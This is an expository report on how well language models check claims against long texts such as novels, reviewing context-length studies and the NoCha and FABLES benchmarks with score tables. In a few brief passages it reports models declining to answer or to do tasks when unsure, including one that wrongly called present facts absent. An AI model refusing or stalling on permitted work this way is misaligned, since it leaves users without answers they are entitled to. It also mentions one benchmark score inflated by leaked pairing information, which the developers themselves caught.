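Models also get little training on long distances between tokens. Long examples are expensive, so developers often train on shorter text than the model will later receive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *MSA* that accuracy can fall severely when position numbers exceed those used in training, so they restart the numbering with each document. Even a long training text contains few examples of the longest distances. A text of 1,000 tokens has 999 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair that is 999 tokens apart.

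Gollapudi and colleagues found a similar problem. Their model, trained on collections of 256 documents, kept some accuracy on collections up to about ten times as long, beyond which its accuracy collapsed. An earlier method, which numbers the documents in order, scored close to zero with 5,000 documents, most of whose numbers had never appeared in training. Replacing the numbers with random labels, with no other change, raised the score to 15.0%.

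### Why the formula can't predict a score

A critic's accuracy can't be read directly off the table of weights, because a trained model does much more than compute one weighted average. Each layer computes several in parallel, in units called attention heads. The small model that Gollapudi and colleagues studied has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in all. Even with 10,000 documents, individual heads gave the right document the top score more often than the model named it. One head that singles out the right document may be enough if later layers use its output well. Later layers may also be able to detect a document that gets only 2% of the weight, if the contributions from the other 98% roughly cancel out.

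Some models also use sparse attention, which gives most tokens no weight. In the variant described in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), if a few tokens score far enough above the rest, they can keep all the weight however long the text becomes. Chen and colleagues built a model that first selects a few documents and then attends only to those. They found that its performance fell by less than 9% as the text grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens.

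The same system did worse when Gollapudi and colleagues tested it on their own collections. Its score fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000. Sparse attention removes the many irrelevant tokens, but the model still has to select the right documents, and these collections contained many near matches.

A model that writes out its reasoning can copy a relevant line from chapter three into that reasoning and work from the copy. Bansal and colleagues prove that, within a single attention layer, a newly written token can carry no more of the evidence than the attention weight it gave that evidence. If no step puts much weight on the line, further steps don't help.

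One study inserted a one-line bug into a large collection of code and showed models between 5 and 10,000 lines around it, keeping the bug and its location the same. Accuracy dropped sharply as the excerpts got longer. Reasoning helped with short excerpts but added little with long ones. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how far a much stronger model can get by reasoning.

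### When the evidence is in hand

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has found the evidence does as well in a long text as in a short one. They used four kinds of short problem: adding three variables from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if it matched exactly.

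The full test covered two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama recited 97.0% of the multiple-choice problems exactly both with and without the essays, but adding the essays lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral could still recite 99% of the variable lists with the essays added, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. The paper reports losses of 13.9% to 85%. The upper figure is Llama's 85-point drop on the sums, although its recitation also worsened there, by 17 points.

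"Perfect retrieval" therefore overstates some of the results. Also, a model that can recite a passage when asked has not necessarily used that passage when it answers without being asked to recite it.

The follow-up experiments are more informative because each one removes a possible cause. Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, which offer little distraction. They then moved the spaces to the front, so that the facts were right beside the question. In another version they masked the filler, so the model gave it no weight and only the distance remained. The table shows the largest loss on any of the four tasks, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

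| Filler | Place of the facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Far from the question | 85 | 66 |
| Spaces | Far from the question | 48 | 30 |
| Spaces | Beside the question | 20 | 17 |
| Masked | Far from the question | 50 | 34 |

Dilution can't explain the result in the last row, because masked filler takes no attention away from the facts. In the row above it, the facts and the question are next to each other, so distance can't explain that result. There seems to be more than one cause, which fits the theory's separate accounts of crowded attention and unfamiliar positions. On programming, though, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and 32 with spaces, so the gap left by masking may itself have hurt performance, because the model's training included no such gaps.

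The row with the facts beside the question is the troubling one for a critic, because pasting the relevant page next to a claim may not restore full accuracy if the rest of the novel stays in the input. In mathematics, Mistral recovered much of its lost accuracy when it recited the evidence and then answered from the recitation alone.

Larger models' scores fell much less. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on mathematics and at most 3.1 on any other task, while Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and gained 6.2 on mathematics. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the paper identifies the model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one place and Claude 3.5 in another, and lists identical results for two different tasks. Spaces are also the mildest filler, and Du and colleagues did not report results for these three models with essays as filler.

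Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) partly fills that gap, since its 18 models included some of the strongest of mid-2025. Chroma sells retrieval software, which is more appealing if long inputs are unreliable, so its report is better as support than as the main evidence. In one experiment, Chroma gave the models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) and once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens). All the model families did better with the short version. The difference was largest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when they were unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give two dates, though it contained both. A critic that did this would wrongly flag supported claims as unsupported.

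### Checking claims in padded text

Fact-checking is closer to a critic's job than sums are. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, label nearly 9,000 claims from three collections as supported or refuted. Each claim came with sentences that support or refute it. They placed these sentences as one block at 11 depths in inputs of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and filled the rest with a Wikipedia article about llamas.

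Models can guess whether many of these claims are true from memory, so the researchers also measured accuracy with no evidence, and with the evidence but no filler. The results for longer text are more informative where the evidence helped. On one collection, HoVer, the evidence raised accuracy by only 1 to 10 points, so longer text could undo only a small gain. The evidence helped most on FEVEROUS, where it raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points. Half of the FEVEROUS claims are true, so guessing gives 50%.

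On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62% with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was in the middle of 16,000 tokens, the model scored 52%, worse than with no evidence and barely better than a coin toss. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 83% at every length when the evidence came first. When the evidence was seven-tenths of the way through, it scored 83% at 2,000 tokens but 64% at 8,000, close to the 62% it scored with no evidence.

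Accuracy generally fell with length and was lower when the evidence was not near the beginning or end, but Qwen3-32B hardly followed this pattern. At nine of the 11 depths, its best FEVEROUS score was on the longest input, and its worst scores were at 4,000 tokens. A dip at one length looks more like a quirk of training than dilution, which should only get worse as text is added.

The longest input here is about an eighth the length of the novel about Ines. Unrelated text, such as an article about llamas, is also easier to tell apart from the evidence than a novel's other scenes, which are about the same people. The experiment is most useful as a warning about small models, some of which lost most of the benefit of having the evidence once the input reached a few dozen pages.

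### Questions about things that aren't there

The claim that Ines visits Rome raises a different problem, because the critic may have to conclude that the novel contains no such visit. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) included questions of that kind. Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, knew the right answers in advance because a program wrote the documents from a database of invented facts. Some questions needed one document and others needed facts from many. A third group asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out.

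The study covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of these, 26 could take inputs of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points between the two lengths. One very small model improved slightly from a very low score, and the others lost between 3.2 points (GLM 4.7) and 28.3 points (Llama 3.3 70B). DeepSeek V3.1, the best model at 128,000 tokens, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%.

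Invented answers also became more common in longer text. Even when Roig used the setting that minimised them for each model, 19 of the 26 models invented more answers about things absent from the text at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. GLM 4.5, which invented the fewest, went from 1.2% to 3.2%. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take the input invented answers to more than 10% of these questions. GLM 4.6 went from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, so a test at 128,000 would have been a poor guide to its behaviour at 200,000.

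A critic with this weakness would let unsupported claims through. It might report finding a visit to Rome that the novel doesn't contain, and so leave the claim off the list of errors the rater sees. Models that were good at finding real facts could still invent others. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% and 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the questions about things that weren't in the text, and Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 50%.

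Roig's task changes somewhat with length because longer inputs contain more documents. Questions that ask for a total over all the documents therefore require more work in a longer input, and scores fell most on these. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 61% on them, compared with 93% to 82% on questions about a single document. The overall median thus mixes the effect of length with the effect of having more work to do. Questions about absent things also mix the two, but so does a critic's work on a claim like the visit to Rome.

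### Losing the place

A critic that works through a long report has to repeat the same small operation many times without skipping a claim or checking it against the wrong evidence. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested this kind of repetition. In three tasks, models received a long list and had to process every entry in order, either working out a sum, sorting a few identifiers or replacing codes with the words they stand for. The fourth task had them rearrange or fill in a table. The total length ran from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, about half input and half output.

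DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best of the seven models that covered every length. Its share of correct entries fell from 90.9% at 4,000 tokens to 55.4% at 128,000, while Qwen3.5 122B fell from 88.3% to 44.1%. The seven models lost an average of 62.8% of their original score. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of work. At the longest length, DeepSeek got 96.1% of sums right but only 26.2% of table entries.

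For a report that has to be right throughout, the share of documents completed without an error is the more worrying figure. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek completed 41 of 240 documents (17.1%) without an error, and four of the seven models had no error-free documents. Each document has hundreds or thousands of entries, so if DeepSeek's errors had been scattered at random, it would have had no error-free documents either. Its errors must have been concentrated in some documents and tasks. A rater who found a few correct verdicts in one report would therefore learn little about the next report.

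Most of the errors seem to come from models losing track of which entry they are on. On the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. A critic could fail in the same way by giving a sensible verdict on the wrong claim. Without numbered entries, scores at the full length fell by 64% on sorting and by 66% on looking up codes. Some of that drop comes from the scoring method, since skipping one line in an unnumbered list misaligns every later line. Still, numbering the claims in a report before a critic checks them takes almost no effort.

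Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, and they left out closed models, which often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Longer inputs also had more entries, so the drop reflects long output and repeated work as well as long input. Checking a two-page summary with forty claims does not require as much output or repeated work. The comparison is more relevant to a critic that must check a report of several hundred claims in a single pass.

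### What lengthening the text can isolate

Of these five studies, the ones by Du, Bernardelle and Chroma's researchers come closest to holding the task fixed. They use the same question and evidence at every length, so a harder question can't explain a drop in scores. Several other causes can still act together, such as competing text, distance from the evidence and positions that were rare in training, and only Du and colleagues made a serious attempt to separate them.

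However, padding such as essays, blank spaces or articles about llamas can be cut without changing the answer, whereas the rest of a novel may change what a passage means. Karpinska and colleagues' comparison of single short stories with whole collections partly avoids this problem, because the surrounding text is at least fiction.

Most of the large losses come from models much weaker than the best of late 2026. The 85-point drop was in an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the fact-checking study tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. Roig tested open-weight models from 2025 or earlier. Chroma included leading closed models, but they are now more than a year old. DeepSeek V4 Flash is recent but ran without reasoning.

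The strongest current models may have little trouble finding the relevant passage in a long text, which is the part of the task that dilution should make hardest. GPT-6 Astra makes few errors on MRCR even with inputs of up to a million tokens, where the idealised calculation gives a relevant token only about 2% of the weight. But MRCR tests retrieval of one item that is certainly present, so it doesn't measure how often the same model would invent a visit to Rome or lose its place in a list of several hundred claims.

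## True and false claims written by readers of novels

Testing whether a language model has understood a novel requires people who have read it, and reading one takes at least a working day. Karpinska and colleagues avoided paying for that time by hiring people who had already read a recent book to write claims about it. The resulting dataset, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Its best-known scores date from mid-2024 and come from models that are now several generations old.

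### How readers wrote the claims

Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024. The other four are classics, including *Little Women* and *The Great Gatsby*. The books range from about 49,000 tokens to about 336,000, and their average length is close to that of the novel about Ines. New books reduce the risk that a model has memorised the text, or was trained on so much writing about it that it can judge a claim without being given the book.

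Eighteen freelancers and five volunteers wrote the claims, and three of the volunteers were researchers on the study. Each reader wrote minimal pairs, in which a true claim and a false claim about the same event differ only in the false detail, and explained what was wrong with the false one. Each claim had to be about a sentence long and indisputably true or false. Karpinska and colleagues asked readers for claims that would be tricky for models, so the false ones had to contain some truth, and swapping one name for another at random was not enough.

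Readers produced six to ten pairs an hour and ran short of good ideas after 10 to 15 pairs per book. In about 30% of the pairs, a language model had written one claim and the reader wrote its counterpart. Two of the researchers then checked every pair.

The NoCha benchmark's website gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. In the true claim, a character called Nusis cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her professional skills. In the false claim, she uses those skills to identify the portal. She fails in the novel because the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify. The false claim may seem plausible if a model misses this revelation.

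To test whether claims about characters and motives are matters of opinion, Karpinska and colleagues had a second reader of each of six books judge claims about it. These readers gave 148 of 152 claims (97.4%) the same label as the writer. In one disputed pair, the second reader had misremembered whether a couple were engaged for two years or three. In another, the writer had confused *The Great Gatsby* with the film. The paper also reports agreement on 72 of 76 whole pairs, or about 95%, though it describes only two disputed pairs.

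That check covered less than a tenth of the pairs, and a few verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the novel. For example, GPT-4o rejected a true claim about why a publisher apologises to the narrator, a reason the novel strongly implies but doesn't state. Still, even if one pair in ten were open to dispute, those pairs would account for less than a quarter of the ones GPT-4o failed.

### Why a model must get both claims right

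Each model received a whole book and one claim, with instructions to answer "true" only if the entire claim was true. It judged the two claims in each pair in separate runs, so it couldn't compare them. Its pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it labelled both claims correctly.

Another case about the same key shows why scoring the two claims as a pair is stricter than scoring them separately. One model labeled both claims false. It rejected the true claim by wrongly stating that the key had not come from a character's wooden chest. The false claim mentions the same chest, but the model did not mark that detail as an error. Separate scoring would have given the model half credit, even though it had apparently misread the book.

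A model that tosses a fair coin for each claim labels both claims correctly in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. A model that guesses one label more often than the other does worse. If it answers "true" with probability p, it labels the true claim correctly with probability p and the false claim with probability 1 − p, so its pair accuracy is p(1 − p). That is 25% when p is ½, 16% when p is 0.8, and zero when the model always answers "true".

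Pair accuracy below 25% can therefore come from a strong preference for one label. With the simpler of two prompts, the small open-weight model Gemma-10M usually answered "true", so it labelled 77.5% of the true claims correctly but only 18.7% of the false ones. Its pair accuracy was 7.5%.

### Scores in 2024

None of the five open-weight models reached 25%. The best, Command R, scored 22.5%. Six closed models, which people can use only through the developers' own services, did better:

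| Model | True claims right | False claims right | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% |

The six models didn't all judge the same pairs. The longer books exceeded the context windows of the two GPT models, and the Gemini models refused about half of the claims, probably because of copyright filters. On the 354 pairs that all six judged, however, the ranking was the same as in the table, and no score differed by more than 2.4 points.

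Asking the models to explain their verdicts made little difference to their overall scores. In a pilot on 176 pairs, GPT-4o scored between 48.3% and 50.0% whether it explained its verdict first, explained it afterwards or gave no explanation. Claude 3 Opus scored 39.8% all three times but got different pairs right, so some of its verdicts on individual claims changed with an instruction unrelated to the book. A rater who sees only one run can't tell which verdicts would change.

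Five of the models had also taken RULER, the set of planted-fact tasks that Hsieh and colleagues built. The table gives each model's NoCha score with whichever prompt suited it better:

| Model | RULER at 128K tokens | NoCha pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| Command R | 76.0% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 43.3% | 14.5% |

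RULER and NoCha rank the five models in the same order, so RULER was some help in choosing between them, but it was a poor guide to how often a model would misjudge a claim about a novel. Command R scored 98% on the plain needle test at this length but did worse than random guessing on NoCha. Guessing scores almost nothing on most RULER tasks and 25% on NoCha, and accounting for this makes the gap larger. RULER also used an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo than NoCha did.

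### Claims about the whole book

Readers sorted 121 of the pairs by how much of the book was needed as evidence. Together, the six closed models got 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs right, 47.6% of the passage-level pairs and 41.6% of the global ones.

Checking a claim about a novel can require combining evidence from different parts of the book. One true claim about *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, a mystery set partly in 1966 and partly in the present, is that a woman named Emily was pregnant with John's child when she disappeared. The 1966 chapters leave open which of two men was the father. In the present-day story, John tells a woman named Annie that he is her grandfather, and Annie's mother was Emily's baby. Gemini 1.5 Pro called the claim false on the grounds that the text never explicitly names the father, which overlooks the evidence in the present-day story.

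Most of the best language models of 2024 did better than chance on NoCha's global pairs, which test claims about a whole book. GPT-4o got 21 of 44 right, where guessing would give 11. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 43% and 46%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36%. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 6 of 23, was at the level of guessing. These scores are poor for a critic, but most of these models were clearly using information from the book. People sometimes cite NoCha as evidence that models do no better than chance on such claims, but the below-chance result is the open-weight models' score on all pairs.

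The sample is too small to support much more than that. The 59.8% figure comes from several models judging the same 15 sentence-level pairs, out of 121 pairs in total. The ordering also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4 Turbo scored 26.5% on passage-level pairs and 45.5% on global ones. The six-point difference between the combined passage and global scores could easily be due to chance.

In the example of Ines and Rome, one line could confirm a visit but only the whole novel could rule it out. The annotations show a similar difference, with readers judging that 38.0% of the true claims and 47.1% of the false ones needed the whole book. The two claims in a pair usually had the same scope, but where they differed, rejecting the false claim tended to require more reading than confirming the true one.

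### Familiar and invented worlds

The type of novel affected scores about as much as the scope of the claim did. Karpinska and colleagues found that the closed models together scored 56.4% on historical fiction (set in the real world before the Second World War), 46.8% on contemporary fiction (set in the real world since then) and 38.8% on speculative fiction (with magic, ghosts or an invented world). GPT-4o's scores varied more, from 70.3% on historical books to 44.2% on speculative ones.

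The likely explanation is that a model can use general knowledge when a story follows the rules of the real world. In a fantasy novel, what an Apoth can do has to be learned from the book. Other differences may contribute. Speculative books were longer on average, although the historical ones were also longer than the contemporary ones and still got better scores. The historical group is small, with 37 pairs for GPT-4o, and its definition covers classics such as *Little Women* that were almost certainly in the models' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42% on both historical and contemporary books.

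No closed model's accuracy correlated significantly with a book's length in tokens. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the stories and claims also differed between books.

### One story or the whole collection

Collections of short pieces allow a fairer test. Karpinska and colleagues used three collections of stories and one of essays, with 69 pairs of claims. Each pair concerned a single piece, so a model could judge the same claims with only that piece or with the entire collection. The pieces averaged 8,500 tokens, and the collections ranged from 81,000 to 129,000.

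Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all 69 pairs both ways. Opus got 44 pairs right with the single story and 26 with the collection, while Sonnet got 35 and 27. For the other models, refusals and window limits got in the way. The 25 pairs that all six models judged in both forms seem to come from just one book:

| Model | One story | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 48% |
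| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 32% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 48% |

A single pair changes the score by four points here, so small differences mean little. The drops for Opus and GPT-4o are large enough to take seriously, and Opus's drop on the larger set is 26 points.

Most of Opus's loss in accuracy came from false claims. Over the 69 pairs, it caught 56 false claims when given the story alone and 43 when given the collection, while the number of true claims it labelled correctly fell only from 55 to 52. Used as a critic, Opus would therefore miss more errors when given the extra text.

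Length explained only some of the errors, though. Opus failed 43 of the 69 pairs when given the whole collection, and still failed 25 when given a single story. GPT-4o failed 24 with single stories. These stories take well under an hour to read, so most of the remaining mistakes must come from combining or judging the evidence.

The experiment may also understate how much length affects models' accuracy in checking claims about a novel, because the stories in a collection, unlike the chapters of a novel, have their own characters and plots.

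### False alarms and misses

All six models except GPT-4o had a marked tendency towards one kind of error, either rejecting true claims or accepting false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 83.5% of the false claims but also 44.7% of the true ones. Claude 3 Opus rejected only 17.8% of the true claims, but it rejected fewer of the false ones (64.7%).

Suppose these models had checked the forty-claim summary from earlier, with its 38 true claims and two false ones, and had been as accurate as they were on NoCha:

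| Model | Expected false alarms | Expected errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.8 | 1.3 |

Even GPT-4o's list of suspected errors would have had about ten entries, with only one or two real errors among them. A list for an actual summary would probably have been better, because the NoCha claims are harder to check than most sentences in a summary. Sonnet would have caught the most errors but produced the worst list, because it rejected so many true claims.

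The instruction to reject a claim if any part of it was false probably caused some of the strictness, but it can't explain why some models given the same prompt did worse on true claims and others on false ones. Neither type of claim is consistently harder. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) trained a small model to check claims about novels and found that it failed on 97 false claims and 37 true ones. They describe this as consistent with NoCha, but four of the six closed models in the NoCha table did worse on true claims, so each model's bias has to be measured separately.

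### When a model gives opposite verdicts

The table of correct labels can also show how reliable a model was when its two verdicts on a pair were consistent, which the paper doesn't state. Verdicts are consistent when the model calls one claim true and the other false, since every pair contains one of each.

GPT-4o judged 617 pairs. It labelled 478 true claims correctly, 468 false claims correctly, and both claims correctly in 344 pairs. The rest follows by subtraction, on the assumption that every response contained a label:

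- In 478 − 344 = 134 pairs, it got only the true claim right, so it called both claims true.
- In 468 − 344 = 124 pairs, it got only the false claim right, so it called both claims false.
- That leaves 617 − 344 − 134 − 124 = 15 pairs in which it got both wrong.

GPT-4o therefore gave two contradictory claims the same label in 258 pairs, or 42%. In the other 359 pairs its verdicts were consistent, and it was right in 344 of them, or 96%. The same subtraction works for four of the other closed models:

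| Model | Both right | Both called true | Both called false | Both wrong | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 344 | 134 | 124 | 15 | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 463 | 307 | 143 | 24 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 384 | 134 | 398 | 21 | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 248 | 105 | 238 | 26 | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 176 | 90 | 226 | 23 | 88% |

These models rarely got both claims in a pair wrong. When they failed, they usually accepted both versions of an event or rejected both. This suggests that one could use a mediocre model as a critic by giving it each claim and a contrary claim in separate runs, and trusting it only when it accepts one and rejects the other.

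The 96% follows partly from simple arithmetic. If GPT-4o's mistakes on the two claims had been independent, it would have got both right in 59% of pairs and both wrong in 5%, so its consistent verdicts would have been right 92% of the time. Keeping only consistent verdicts therefore removes many errors even if the model is no better at judging those pairs than others. It also leaves the remaining claims without a usable verdict, which was two in five for GPT-4o and more than half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

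The greater difficulty is that a rater has to write the contrary claim without knowing the answer, whereas the people who wrote NoCha's contrary claims knew it. A rater who doubts that the mill burned down in May doesn't know that it burned down in March. If the rater guesses April, both claims are false, and a critic is right to reject both. The rater could always write a plain denial ("the mill did not burn down in May"), but NoCha's pairs don't show how well models would judge denials written by someone who doesn't know the book.

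Knowing which true and false claims are paired can make it much easier to tell them apart. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking claims about tables and figures in scientific papers, which also come in true and false pairs. A combination of several models reached a pair accuracy of 93.5% when it used the pairing. The best single model, Claude Fable 5, scored 74.4% when it judged each claim separately. The developers had first obtained 99.4% for that model, but found that the file behind that score had used hidden information about which claims belonged together.

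### Turning single-claim scores into pair scores

Some later studies score NoCha claims one at a time, so guessing gives 50%. The same performance looks much better scored this way than as pair accuracy, so comparing the two scores directly can suggest progress where there was none. Either score can be used to calculate simple bounds on the other.

Let a be the average accuracy on single claims, over complete pairs. Let P be the share of pairs with both claims right, S the share with exactly one right and Z the share with none right, so that P + S + Z = 1. Each pair with one right claim contributes half a pair's worth of correct labels:

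a = P + S/2

Replacing S with 1 − P − Z and rearranging gives:

P = 2a − 1 + Z

Since Z can't be negative, pair accuracy is at least 2a − 1. Since S can't be negative, the first equation shows that pair accuracy is at most a. A model that labels 80% of single claims correctly therefore has a pair accuracy between 60% and 80%.

Pair accuracy has been close to the lower bound because Z, the share of pairs in which a model gets both claims wrong, has been small. GPT-4o got 946 of 1,234 single claims right, or 76.7%, which gives a lower bound of 53.3%. It got both claims wrong in 15 pairs, which adds 2.4 points and brings its actual pair accuracy to 55.8% after rounding. For the other four models in the previous table, Z was between 2% and 5%.

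The newer figures in *SciTrue* follow a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5 had an F1 score of 86.3% on single claims and a pair accuracy of 74.4%, while GPT-5.5 had 84.5% and 69.9%. F1 is often close to accuracy when there are equal numbers of true and false claims. If the two were equal here, the lower bounds on pair accuracy would be 72.6% and 69.0%, just under the actual results.

### Scores since 2024

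OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1, has the highest pair accuracy that a paper gives for a model reading NoCha's novels directly, at 67.4%. Pham and colleagues listed the score in February 2025, when o1-preview led the benchmark. It was nearly 12 points above GPT-4o's original score, but o1-preview still failed about one pair in three. The comparison with GPT-4o is not exact because the NoCha team keeps adding books and has put more emphasis on claims that require longer reading.

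Pham and colleagues also tried to improve small models by training them. They took 479 out-of-copyright novels, had a language model outline every chapter, and used the outlines to generate 19,000 true and false claims with explanations. Training on the books and these claims raised scores on NoCha from below the guessing level to a little above it, from 16.5% to 32.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 24.1% to 32.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

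They built the claims from outlines because a model couldn't reliably write good ones from a full book. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of true and false claims from the whole text, only 27% of the 52 claims they inspected had no faults. Some of the supposedly false claims were true, and many explanations cited the wrong chapters. With outlines, 83% had no faults. Machine-written claims cost about five cents each, against $1.70 for a reader's, but a test with a substantial share of faulty claims can't measure a strong critic accurately.

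*ClueWeaver* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists NoCha scores of 64.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60.4% for GPT-5 nano, both small, inexpensive models. These scores probably aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 55.8%, because the study appears to score single claims rather than pairs. It has 111 NoCha items, each with one output, and an odd number of claims can't form complete pairs. A small model that could see only about the first 30,000 tokens of each book scored 49.5%, about what guessing would give on single claims.

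If the items did form pairs, Haiku's pair accuracy would be between 30% and 65%, and GPT-5 nano's between 21% and 60%. If few pairs were entirely wrong, as in 2024, both would be near the bottom of those ranges and well below GPT-4o. Haiku's 64.9% is best compared with GPT-4o's 76.7% on single claims, but only roughly, because Zhu and colleagues cut off text beyond 126,976 tokens and limited each answer to 128 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. Their paper is mainly about a method that selects passages for a small model to read.

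*Mindscape Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a best pair accuracy of 55.6%. But the models it tested worked from retrieved excerpts and a summary, and the claims came from NoCha's small public sample.

No paper seems to have reported NoCha pair accuracy for the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, with the whole novel as input. These models find planted facts far better than GPT-4o did and have had two more years of training in reasoning, so they would very likely score higher, though how much higher is unknown. The results on scientific tables are a reason for some caution, because Claude Fable 5 failed a quarter of those pairs even though it didn't have to search a novel.

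The benchmark's design helps explain the gap. The team has released only a sample of claims about classics, because most of the books are under copyright and it wants to keep developers from training on the answers. Outsiders can't run the full test on a new model or inspect the claims a model got wrong. The sample is a weak substitute because models have already learned about the classics in training. GPT-4o got 11 of 15 pairs right on *The Great Gatsby*, or 73%, compared with 55% on the newer books. The full test is also expensive. In 2024, running it on Claude 3 Opus cost about $3,350 because the model had to process an entire book for every claim.

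### From novels to reports

A rater is more likely to need help with a long report than with a fantasy novel, and Karpinska and colleagues say it's unclear how their results would transfer to other kinds of text. Novels often leave the reader to infer what happened, and their narrators may lie. The writer of a report usually wants the reader to know the conclusion and states it, perhaps more than once, so reports should be easier for a critic to check.

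The genre results are consistent with this, since models did best when the book's world resembled the real one. But a critic that relies on general knowledge is least dependable when the source is surprising. Suppose a report shows that a new drug did worse than the old one, but a summary says it did better. The false claim is more plausible than the true one to anyone who hasn't read the report. Karpinska and colleagues chose fiction partly to keep models from relying on outside knowledge, so their benchmark can't measure how often a critic would make this mistake.

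NoCha may differ from checking an ordinary summary more in its claims than in its books. NoCha's readers were trying to catch models out, so they used small details that a summary would omit. Pham and colleagues found that claims generated from outlines were much easier. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.0% on those pairs and 24.1% on NoCha. Sentences in a model-written summary are probably more like the outline claims, because a summary also concentrates on main events. A critic could therefore be much more accurate on an ordinary summary than on NoCha, although the errors that matter most to a rater may be the subtle ones that NoCha's readers tried to write.

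## Other tests on whole books and sets of documents

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected errors that models had made while summarising novels, then tested whether other models could find them. This is much closer to a critic's job than the test in NoCha, where readers wrote claims intended to fool models.

### Errors that models really made

The study covered 26 books from 2023 and 2024, averaging about 121,000 tokens. Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. People who had read the books labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Labelling the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours.

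Only five of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims. Readers rejected 11% of the claims in GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries and found another 13% only partly supported. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 2% and 7%. One rejected claim was that a woman named Patricia confronts the person who sold her daughter's manuscript, which she never does in the novel. Half of the rejected claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, and 37% contradicted explicit statements in the book.

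The researchers tested models as checkers on seven books, each under 125,000 tokens, with 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. The model received the whole book and one claim at a time. On unfaithful claims, Claude 3 Opus reached an F1 of 58.2% and GPT-4 Turbo 38.6%. A checker that flagged every claim as unfaithful would have scored 17%.

The paper also gives F1 for the faithful claims, and together the two scores fit only one set of counts for each model:

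| Checker with the whole book | Errors caught, of 69 | False alarms, of 654 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 41 | 31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 48 |

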